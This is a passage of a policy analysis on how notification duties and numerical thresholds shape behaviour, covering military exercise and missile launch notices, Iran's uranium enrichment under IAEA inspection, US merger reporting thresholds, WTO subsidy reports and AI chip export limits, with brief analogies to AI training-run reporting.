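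Taranov thinks Russia made this reduction because it needed its soldiers in Ukraine. That is more plausible than crediting the threshold, since staying just below 13,000 had never before required Russia to cut a real exercise so sharply. By 10 September, 88 railway wagons had brought an estimated 350 to 500 Russian soldiers to Belarus, compared with 7,635 wagons before the invasion. Lithuanian intelligence expected about 30,000 troops across Russia and Belarus, 8,000 of them in Belarus. Taranov concluded from the small deployment that the exercise posed no threat of a full-scale invasion. He could not have concluded this from Belarus's declaration, because Belarus had made similar ones in 2021 and 2022.

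### Notice of missile launches

Russia has a much better record of giving notice of missile launches. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a land-based intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date and the launch and impact areas. In 2023, when Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, a deputy foreign minister said that all notices would stop. The government corrected him within a day, saying it would keep sending those required by the 1988 agreement.

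India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2005. Each must give at least three days' notice before testing a ballistic missile, and must keep launch sites at least 40 kilometres and impact areas at least 75 kilometres from their shared border. The agreement has lasted through several crises and an exchange of missile strikes in May 2025. It does not cover cruise missiles. In August 2005, after the two governments had settled the text but before they signed it, Pakistan tested a cruise missile without notice and said it had no duty to warn India.

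The Hague Code of Conduct, which is politically but not legally binding, asks its members to notify one another of ballistic missile and space rocket launches. It began with 93 member states in 2002 and now has more than 140, but China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have never joined. Compliance has been uneven. For several years the United States did not send these notices, and in 2008 Russia stopped sending its own in protest. The United States began giving notice of most of its launches around 2010.

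One explanation for these records is that sending a launch notice takes little effort and may save the sender from a catastrophe. A long-range missile can reach its target in about half an hour, so the other side has only minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar operators mistook for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had sent notice weeks earlier, but it never reached the operators.

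If this explanation is right, states will give notice when a mistake would be dangerous enough, even if no rule requires it. China did so in September 2024, when it warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, although the two had no agreement on such notices. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro without warning Ukraine. The 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range, but Russia still warned the United States about half an hour beforehand so that Washington would not mistake the missile for a nuclear one.

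The lapses under the Hague Code also fit this pattern. While the United States and Russia neglected their notices to the Code's other members, they continued to warn each other, where a mistake would be most dangerous. North Korea has repeatedly told Japan about satellite launches in advance but seldom gives notice of its weapons tests, presumably because it wants them to be alarming. Large exercises can also be used to alarm other countries. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Russia's silence about the size of Zapad-2017 encouraged exaggerated reports in the Western press, and NATO says one of Russia's aims is to make Russia's neighbours feel at risk.

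But two other differences could explain much of the contrast. Early-warning satellites detect a large missile within about a minute of launch, so a government gains little by hiding it. The 1988 agreement also covers every launch of the missiles it names, so a government cannot avoid giving notice by staying just below a threshold or dividing a launch into smaller ones. We cannot tell from the evidence how much these differences matter compared with the fear that a launch will be misread, though Russia's warning about the missile it fired at Dnipro suggests that the fear matters by itself.

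The same fear might support the US–China channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026. But it gives a company little reason to report an ordinary training run, because nobody would mistake one for an attack.

None of these agreements requires a state to build fewer or weaker missiles. India first tested the Agni-V, which can travel more than 5,000 kilometres, in 2012, and Pakistan tested its longest-range missile, the Shaheen-III, in 2015. The 2005 agreement covered both tests and probably made them less alarming, and in that respect easier to carry out.

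## Iran's uranium enrichment under inspection

A launch notice covers a single event, but Iran built up its ability to make bomb fuel over about two decades while being monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Iran stayed below one limit in 2012–2013, kept to a stricter one in 2016–2018, and exceeded a series of limits from 2019. Inspectors had access to its main enrichment plants in all three periods, so better detection cannot explain why Iran held back in some years and not in others.

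### Why most of the work comes early

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant spins uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges that gradually separate the two. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bombs generally use about 90%.

Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. If a plant turns a mass $F$ of feed into a mass $P$ of product and a mass $T$ of waste, with uranium-235 fractions $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_T$, the work is

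$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

For a fixed amount of uranium-235 in the product, and with 0.3% left in the waste, the formula gives these shares.

| Enrichment | Uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 140 | 0% |
| 5% | 20 | 67% |
| 20% | 5 | 89% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 97% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 100% |

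Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into removing the first 120 or so uranium-238 atoms for each atom of uranium-235. A country that makes reactor fuel at 5% has already done two-thirds of the enrichment work for a bomb. The later steps from 5% to weapons grade look the most alarming but are the easiest.

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Building the bomb takes longer. In October 2012, *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) cited an estimate of two to four months for Iran. *Tehran Could Get Its First Bomb Now in Just Six Short Weeks* (Jones) gave a shorter time than the two months Jones had estimated the previous May.

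Breakout time also limits how long other governments have to respond. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* (2025). If a six-week breakout began just after a monthly visit, governments would have about two weeks to act after the next visit.

### What safeguards require

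Iran ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1974. The agreement requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it, but does not limit enrichment. Jones writes that Iran could even enrich to weapons grade at its known plants if it notified the IAEA in advance. The safeguards therefore work as a notice requirement, backed by unusually thorough inspection.

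From 2006, the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2012) described all enrichment at Iran's declared plants as both under safeguards, which meant inspectors were measuring it, and contrary to UN resolutions.

The rules also determine how early a state must give notice. Under the original rule, a state normally had to send design information for a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material was due there. A newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires this information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in February 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities that does not apply it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Under the older rule, as under the AI order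 that President Trump signed in June 2026, notice comes only after most of the work is complete.

### The line on the cartoon bomb

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line near the top. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’ for action* reported that he said Iran would finish "medium enrichment" by the next spring or summer, and that the line should come before that. Medium enrichment meant 20%, and Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20% uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. Ben Zion's *Netanyahu* reports that an Israeli interviewer asked him the next day about a figure of 240 kilograms. Other analysts gave figures from about 220 to 260 kilograms.

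The United States refused to set its own ultimatum. But BICOM, a British group that publishes analysis on Israel, pointed out that anyone could follow Iran's progress towards Netanyahu's line in the IAEA's quarterly reports.

| IAEA report | 20% gas made so far | Still held as gas | Share of new gas converted since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg | |
| November 2012 | 233 kg | 135 kg | About 0% |
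| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg | 48% |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg | 92% |

The production figures come from the IAEA's reports, including the one in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012). The Arms Control Association's *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications* (2012) gives the August 2012 stock, and the shares are calculated by subtraction.

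Iran kept producing about 45 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20% each quarter. It stayed below the line by converting more of the gas into uranium oxide, a powder that centrifuges cannot enrich, to make fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran. If it had converted none after November 2012, it would have held about 275 kilograms of the gas by August 2013. Its actual stock was about 196 kilograms in November 2013, according to the IAEA (2013).

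### Why Iran stayed below it

Iran converted more of its new gas as its stock approached the line, which one would expect if it was trying not to cross it. The Iran Times concluded that Iran had taken Netanyahu's threat seriously. It added that the research reactor already had all the fuel it needed, and that Iran had not explained why it kept making more.

But Iran had begun converting gas before the speech. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog by arms control specialists, noted that the stock of 20% gas shrank slightly between May and August 2012. Iranian officials had also said they wanted to build four or five more research reactors, which would need fuel. Iran's own plans can explain why it had a conversion programme. They explain less well why conversion stopped in the autumn of 2012, when the stock was low, and took nearly all the new gas the following summer. A technical delay followed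 by a backlog could have produced the same pattern, so four reports cannot show whether the speech caused it.

Sanctions were hurting Iran's economy, but they were imposed for enrichment in general and did not depend on whether Iran held 190 or 250 kilograms of gas enriched to 20%. Iran also kept expanding the rest of the programme. Between the August and November 2012 reports, it installed 991 centrifuges at its main plant at Natanz and 644 at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Sanctions better explain why Iran was willing to negotiate in 2013 than why it stayed below Netanyahu's figure.

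The effect of the line is hard to separate from that of the threat behind it. Iran had reason to be cautious because it feared an Israeli attack, and it knew from the line roughly where to be cautious. The same line from a government that would never use force would probably have mattered much less. Iran also gave up little by respecting the line, because it could convert the oxide back into gas, as the Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) explains. Most likely, Iran used a conversion programme it already had to avoid a plausible attack.

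Iran's capability kept growing despite that restraint. More centrifuges and a larger stock of uranium enriched to 5% both shorten breakout time, and Netanyahu's red line covered neither. Arms Control Wonk argued that Iran probably already had enough 20% enriched uranium for a realistic first weapon when Netanyahu drew the line. Altman and Miller study how states exploit such gaps in nuclear red lines.

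Even the apparently precise figure was open to dispute. In 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said Iran had crossed the line, and Netanyahu said it had not, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*. Iran had by then made more than 240 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20% but held much less, and a leader who wants to avoid starting a war has good reason to count only the amount still held.

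### A limit with a reward

In November 2013 Iran and six powers reached an interim deal. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, and by September 2014 it had no uranium gas enriched to 20% left, according to the IAEA (2014). Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake", although it removed the stock he had warned about. The Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line* (2013) argued that by his own measure he should have welcomed the deal.

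The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. It capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium gas at 300 kilograms, and Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. The negotiators aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more. Inspectors also gained access to the workshops that made centrifuges. In exchange, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions, which they could restore if Iran broke the deal.

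Iran kept to the agreement's main limits. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, cites 16 consecutive IAEA reports that verified this, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026). Najafi is not a neutral source, but the Trump administration, which disliked the agreement, also certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017.

These limits were much stricter than Netanyahu's line, and Iran would not have adopted them without the deal. The agreement is therefore good evidence that a limit can hold back a capability when inspectors can check it and the actor loses something valuable by crossing it, but not that monitoring alone can do so.

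President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, while European governments tried and largely failed to preserve the agreement's economic benefits. By then Iran was already facing much of the penalty for breaking the agreement, though it was still complying. A penalty deters a country only if the country can avoid it by holding back, as Altman and Powers argue about sanctions on Russia.

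### Step by step to 60%

In May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing parts of the agreement, and it took further steps about every 60 days over the following months. In July it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Inspectors reported each step, and Iran presented the early ones as reversible if it received the promised relief from sanctions.

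Hassan Rouhani, whose government had negotiated the agreement, was still president when Iran began enriching to 60%, so a change of government does not explain the reversal.

Monitoring got worse during this period. In February 2021 Iran withdrew the wider access it had granted under the agreement, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras and other equipment. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. But until June 2025 inspectors could still measure the declared uranium. They visited Iranian facilities almost daily during that time, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

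By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times the 2015 limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was at 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and 184 kilograms was at 20%. These newer figures count only the uranium, which makes up about two-thirds of the gas by weight, so the 20% stock came to about 270 kilograms of gas. That stock alone exceeded the line Netanyahu had drawn in 2012, though by then the 60% stock was more worrying.

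### Why nobody stopped it for years

Each step Iran took was small compared with the war that might have been needed to prevent the next one. CSIS's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* argued that Iran's early steps were an attempt to gain leverage and did not justify a red line or military action. That was reasonable when Iran had only slightly exceeded 3.67% enrichment. But a government could make a similar argument at 20%, and then at 60%, without ever deciding to accept Iran having enough uranium for ten bombs.

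American warnings did not identify a stopping point either. According to Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?*, the Biden administration promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon, and its envoy said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Hymans and Gratias had earlier distinguished President Obama's red line, an Iranian weapon, from Netanyahu's, the capability to make one. Iran could do nearly all the work of enrichment without crossing Obama's line. In 2024 JINSA, which favours a tougher policy, was still urging American leaders in *Blocking the Breakout* to declare and enforce a red line.

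Iran did face weaker responses, but it often reacted by expanding its enrichment program. After the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, which Iran blamed on Israel, its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%. Iran announced enrichment to 60% two days after sabotage at Natanz in April 2021. When the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced another expansion, according to a joint Western statement published by the US State Department (2024). The responses did not stop the expansion, though Iran may have already planned some of these steps and used the attacks as an excuse.

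Good monitoring may also have made it easier for governments to hold off on attacking. The IAEA's reports showed that Iran had not begun enriching to 90%, and before June 2025 the agency had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. Governments could reasonably expect to notice if Iran made a final move to build a weapon, and an attack would risk ending the monitoring that would warn them.

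For four years Iran accumulated no known stock of uranium enriched above 60%, although at that level only about 3% of the work towards weapons grade remained. This fits a fear that going further would bring an American attack, but it also fits the claim Iran has always made, that it does not want a bomb.

### The strikes and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day. Israel attacked on 13 June, before the visit could take place (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

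Neither country had publicly named an amount of 60% uranium that would trigger an attack. Trump had set a 60-day deadline for a new deal, which had just passed, but the deadline did not define how much uranium was too much. Iran had passed limit after limit for six years without a decisive response, so it had reason to think one unlikely. The possibility of an attack did not prevent Iran from building up its stock, though the eventual attack punished it for doing so.

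The strikes destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and badly damaged the others. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons but that Iran could rebuild. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

Inspectors lost track of that uranium. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, then agreed in September to a plan to resume inspections. The UN reimposed sanctions later that month, and Iran cancelled the plan in November. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites in the meantime, but stopped work again when the United States and Israel launched a second war on 28 February 2026. Since then Iran has let them into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

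In September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any resolution. In November Grossi reported that his inspectors still could not establish the location or condition of the enriched uranium. Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches uranium, but nobody outside Iran can confirm this. Commercial satellites have photographed vehicles near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored its uranium enriched to 60%, but the images cannot show what is inside.

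Najafi says inspectors' information could help the United States and Israel choose targets. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that Iran, Russia and China want an end to the attacks and guarantees against new ones before full inspections resume. Western governments reply, according to the same article, that Iran has no right to suspend its obligations. Fear of attack cannot explain why Iran removed the cameras in 2022, three years before the strikes, but it is a believable reason for keeping inspectors out now. It resembles the fear that Coe and Vaynman attribute to Iraq in the 1990s.

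Governments that threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects would face a similar difficulty, and a trained model is much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium.

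## Notification duties in mergers, trade and AI chip exports

Iran's restraint varied with sanctions, threats and diplomacy, so the effect of any one limit is hard to isolate. US merger law offers a cleaner test. In 2001 Congress abruptly ended the duty to notify the government in advance for thousands of company takeovers, without changing which takeovers were legal.

### A sudden rise in the merger threshold

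A completed merger is hard to undo. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and reached the Supreme Court seven times, according to *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019). Before 1976, companies could merge quietly and then drag out any lawsuit. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of that year required companies planning a larger merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait 10 to 30 days before completing it.

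The Act determines only which mergers companies have to report. Another law, the Clayton Act, forbids mergers of any size that may substantially reduce competition. Congress exempted small deals from notice on the assumption that they seldom harm competition. *Stealth Mergers* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2024) explains that the exemption saves money and time if that assumption holds.

Accounts differ on how far the threshold rose in 2001. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) gives an increase from $10 million to $50 million, while Stapp gives $15 million as the starting point. Both starting figures come from the old law. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (Wollmann, 2023) reports that this law exempted deals worth less than $15 million if the smaller company held less than $10 million in assets. The threshold has grown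 with the economy since 2005 and is now about $134 million.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the change to test whether notice deters mergers between competitors. He separated deals that the new threshold exempted from deals large enough to require notice both before and after the change. His *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives these yearly averages.

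| | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notices | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt deals: mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Larger deals: notices | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |
| Larger deals: mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |

Investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, although the agencies were still free to open them. (The 12 is partly a guess. Wollmann could see only the Justice Department's investigations of unreported deals, and doubled them to allow for the FTC's.)

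The merger totals are harder to read. Mergers of all sizes became rarer after the boom of the late 1990s, and the newly exempt ones fell by 25%, compared with 17% for the larger ones. On these totals alone, one might conclude that the duty to report had encouraged mergers. Wollmann therefore looked separately at mergers between competitors, which antitrust law is most likely to stop. If $\Delta H$ is the change in the yearly number of mergers between competitors, and $\Delta N$ the change in the number of other mergers, he calculated

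$$(\Delta H_{\text{exempt}} - \Delta N_{\text{exempt}}) - (\Delta H_{\text{large}} - \Delta N_{\text{large}}) \approx 324.$$

The first bracket removes anything that affected all small mergers, such as a recession. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general change in how attractive it was to buy a competitor. That leaves about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year, which Wollmann attributes to the exemption.

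The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When Wollmann left out deals above $150 million, to make the larger mergers more comparable with the small ones, the estimate fell to 235. Leaving out the software industry gave 241. In percentage terms, the first check implies an increase of about 21%. With about 570 newly exempt mergers between competitors a year, that would be only about 100 extra deals, though this is still a substantial effect for a change in a reporting rule. The raw-count and percentage estimates differ because competitors account for only about a third of mergers. When a recession cuts every kind of merger by the same percentage, the other two-thirds lose more deals, so a comparison of raw counts can partly reflect this difference rather than a rise in mergers between competitors.

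Before 2001 the agencies investigated only about 8% of the notices they received for deals of this size, and they stopped about 13 mergers of all sizes a year. Notice could still deter mergers because the risk of a challenge was concentrated in the deals most likely to harm competition. Two companies that dominate a market expect the agencies to object, so they may never propose a merger they would have to report. In terms of the condition for a single developer, a harmful merger already faced a likely and costly response once the agencies knew about it, and the exemption lowered the chance that they would know.

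Companies also lowered that chance themselves. Antitrust lawyers warn clients that announcing an unreported deal may attract the agencies' attention, and Wollmann found that by 2011 mergers with an undisclosed price had risen by nearly 50% relative to mergers with a published price. Companies would have had little reason to disclose less if they had thought their unreported deals were safe from challenge.

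### Whether the deterred mergers were harmful

Stapp accepts that the higher threshold increased merger activity but objects that Wollmann had not shown any harm to competition. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, and such codes are often much broader than real markets. Stapp cites a review of 80 price-fixing indictments, which found that in 52 of them the industry was at least 100 times larger than the affected market. The number of blocked mergers fell from about 13 a year to 9, too small a change to show that enforcement had weakened. Companies might also have been avoiding mistaken enforcement, paperwork or uncertainty.

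Savings on paperwork are a poor explanation, because they applied to every newly exempt merger, yet mergers between competitors rose relative to others. Fear of mistaken enforcement is harder to rule out. Even a harmless merger between competitors carries some risk of a long investigation, so the old threshold may have deterred such deals along with harmful ones. Wollmann wrote in 2019 that his findings did not support one policy over another.

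Wollmann's later paper on kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, directly addresses the question of harm. It covers about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which companies had to report. Patients need treatment several times a week and rarely travel far for it, so a market may contain only two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million. The government sets most prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality.

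When a reported takeover would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer sell clinics in up to about 90% of cases. It almost never did so for takeovers exempt from reporting, even those that created a local monopoly. After exempt takeovers that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government about $10 million, partly because companies would not have proposed most of the harmful deals.

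The contrast in enforcement is the most convincing part, because it compares takeovers that would have had similar effects on local competition. The $2.1 billion comes from a model of what would have happened, and it leaves out what companies would have spent on reporting. One would also expect small mergers to do unusual harm in dialysis. For hospital mergers, researchers have found no difference in average price increases between reported and unreported deals. The dialysis results answer Stapp for one industry. Wollmann expects that many others would show the same, which is plausible but untested.

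### Deals priced just below the line

Some companies avoid notification by adjusting the price of a deal. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) examines US mergers from 2001 to 2019 and finds 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the notification threshold.

Companies often choose round numbers for deal values, so a cluster of deals near a threshold can mislead. In Wollmann's data, 293 deals are valued at exactly $50 million, while neighbouring $100,000 bands contain ten or fewer each, so he did not rely on bunching as evidence. But the results that Kepler and colleagues summarise for the CLS Blue Sky Blog make coincidence unlikely. The threshold has changed every year since 2005, usually to a figure that isn't round, and they report that the cluster moves with it. They found no such cluster in the hotel and property industries,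 where companies never have to give notice, or just below the threshold due to apply the following year.

The contracts suggest how companies keep deals below the threshold. Deals just under it more often include earnouts, later payments that depend on how the purchased business performs and leave room for argument about what the deal is worth today. Buyers also pay smaller premiums in these deals and more often keep the seller's chief executive in a job, which may explain why the seller accepts a lower price. Deals cluster most strongly below the threshold when the two companies compete in the same industry, especially in the same area or in a concentrated market.

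Kepler and colleagues also find signs of harm. Profit margins across an industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more after competitors merged in a deal just below the threshold than after a deal just above it. Their direct evidence on consumer prices is thin because it compares only three acquisitions, one of them just below the threshold.

Companies take a legal risk by doing this, since the Act forbids them to structure a deal to avoid notice. Wollmann thinks that risk explains why he found no bunching among dialysis mergers. The practice is also small compared with the wider effect of the exemption. Kepler and colleagues estimate that the agencies would have opened 4% to 6% more in-depth investigations if they had reviewed all the suspicious deals just below the threshold. Most of the mergers that the exemption encouraged were probably well below the threshold, where no company needed to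 lower the price to avoid notice. A regulator who measured the effect of an AI reporting threshold only by the models just beneath it could miss projects that developers had abandoned or shrunk to well below the threshold.

### Subsidies that governments do not report

Governments have a similar duty to report subsidies to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but with much weaker enforcement. The *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (1994) bans some subsidies and lets members act against others that harm them. Members must report their subsidies to a committee, where other governments can ask about them. Reporting a subsidy does not affect whether it is legal.

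WTO members had to send their latest full subsidy reports by 30 June 2025. Sixteen months later, 73 members (44%) had done so and 93 had not, according to *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The rate for reports due in 1995 is 77%, though members have had three decades to send those late, so the comparison may exaggerate the decline. Even 77% would be very low for a merger law.

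A government that fails to report a trade measure, such as a subsidy, usually faces no automatic penalty, as the Hinrich Foundation's *What happens when countries fail to notify new trade measures* explains. Other members may question it in committee and can report the subsidy on its behalf, as the United States did in 2011 for nearly 200 Chinese programmes. By contrast, a company that fails to report a large US merger risks a fine of more than $50,000 a day.

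A truthful report can also hurt the government that sends it, because other countries may use it to bring a complaint or to justify an extra tariff on the subsidised goods (a "countervailing duty" in the agreement). Staying silent denies them that evidence and has almost no consequences for the government. The government is in a similar position to the developer in the earlier example, who would rather risk discovery than report its training run, except that the WTO rule carries no fine for silence.

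Some governments may lack the staff to find and describe all their subsidies, as one would expect under the managerial view of compliance. The WTO Secretariat offers to help developing countries do this, but only nine of the 33 members it invited to a session in November 2026 had said they would take part. The poor response suggests that many governments do not see reporting as a priority, though some may also lack the staff to attend the training.

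None of these figures shows that the duty has led a government to subsidise less. Discussion in WTO committees may achieve a little more. Members raised 241 concerns about one another's trade measures in the Council for Trade in Goods between 1995 and May 2026, and the complaining governments reported 85 as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Some of those disputes would have ended without the Council. At the Council meeting described there, members asked the Secretariat for an annual report on how many notices governments send and how late they are.

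Under import surveillance, a government requires importers to obtain a document before their goods arrive, but issues it automatically to anyone who applies. In a 1994 analysis of the European Community's use of surveillance, the economist Alan Winters argued that it could restrain trade without forbidding any, because exporters might sell less if they feared that a surge in imports would lead to a quota.

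The European Union introduced surveillance of steel imports in May 2016. The European Commission later calculated that imports had risen by about 60% between 2013 and 2017. Most of this growth came before the scheme could have had much effect, and imports then grew more slowly, as Winters's argument would predict. But the EU was also imposing anti-dumping duties on several kinds of Chinese steel at the time, and these are a more likely cause of the slowdown. The Commission did not think surveillance was enough, and in July 2018 the EU introduced quotas, with a 25% tariff on steel above them.

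### Chips designed to fit the limits

US controls on AI chips set numerical limits on hardware, and Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has repeatedly designed products to fall just below them. The first version, in October 2022, required a licence to sell a chip to China if it reached two limits at once. One was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The other was a score of 4,800 for computing performance, which the government calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handled. Nvidia's A100 reached 600 exactly on the first measure. On the second it scored

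$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992.$$

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it offered them the H800, a version of its newer H100 chip. The H800 exchanged data at less than half the H100's speed but scored about 15,800 for computing performance, more than three times the limit. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both computing performance and data speed, so Nvidia could reduce whichever mattered less to its customers.

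The slower connections were a nuisance when thousands of chips had to work together, but Chinese engineers could write software to reduce the problem. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, reported that it trained its V3 model with 2,048 H800s, the chips whose connection speed the US government had limited. V3 was a leading model, and DeepSeek built R1 on it.

In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed and kept the performance limit of 4,800. It added a measure of performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area in square millimetres, to stop companies from getting round the rule with many small chips. It also created a middle band of data-centre chips, below the level that always required a licence but powerful enough to cause concern.

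For that band it introduced a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A company could sell such a chip to China without a licence if it notified the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs export controls, at least 25 days beforehand. The Bureau used that time to decide whether to allow the sale or require a licence. The exception also covered consumer graphics cards that scored 4,800 or more. Like a US merger notice, the exception combined a duty to report with a waiting period and the possibility of refusal.

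Nvidia responded with four new products for China. The scores below follow from the chips' published specifications.

| Chip | Performance score | Density | Limit where notice would have begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D (consumer card) | About 4,700 | Not relevant | Score of 4,800 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

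All four were just below a limit at which Nvidia would have had to give notice, and far below the stricter limits for data-centre chips. Nvidia gave up a lot of performance to avoid the notice band. A chip as large as the H20 could have scored almost 4,800, twice the H20's score, and still have qualified for the exception. Nvidia evidently preferred a weaker chip that it could sell freely to a stronger one whose sale the government might stop after each notice.

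Nvidia had good reason to doubt that a notice would be a formality. In early 2024 its rival AMD hoped to sell a slowed-down AI chip to China, but US officials reportedly judged it too powerful and told the company to apply for a licence. Outsiders cannot easily tell how typical that was, because US law keeps most export filings confidential and they cannot count the notices or the refusals.

The two rounds of limits also show that a chip designed to fit a limit may lose very little capability or a great deal. The H800 kept essentially all of the H100's computing performance that matters for training AI, while the H20 had about 15% of it. The second round was stricter mainly because it measured what Chinese developers most wanted. But it did not cover memory, and the H20 had more memory than the original H100 and could read it faster. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic when generating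 text with a trained model, so the H20 was much better at running AI models than one would expect from its score.

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to let China do AI, she would restrict its export the very next day. Nvidia nevertheless sold the H20, a chip designed to fit within the export limits, for more than a year. In April 2025, under a new administration, the government required a licence for it, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change. A company facing such a warning may reasonably decide to sell as many chips as it can before the government acts.

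Notified Advanced Computing was still in the export regulations at the start of 2026, but it no longer determined which chips China could buy. The H20 had never reached the notice threshold but still needed a licence, while a January 2026 rule allowed officials to consider licences for much faster chips, including Nvidia's H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. The administration was by then deciding chip by chip, so being well below an old limit gave a chipmaker little assurance.

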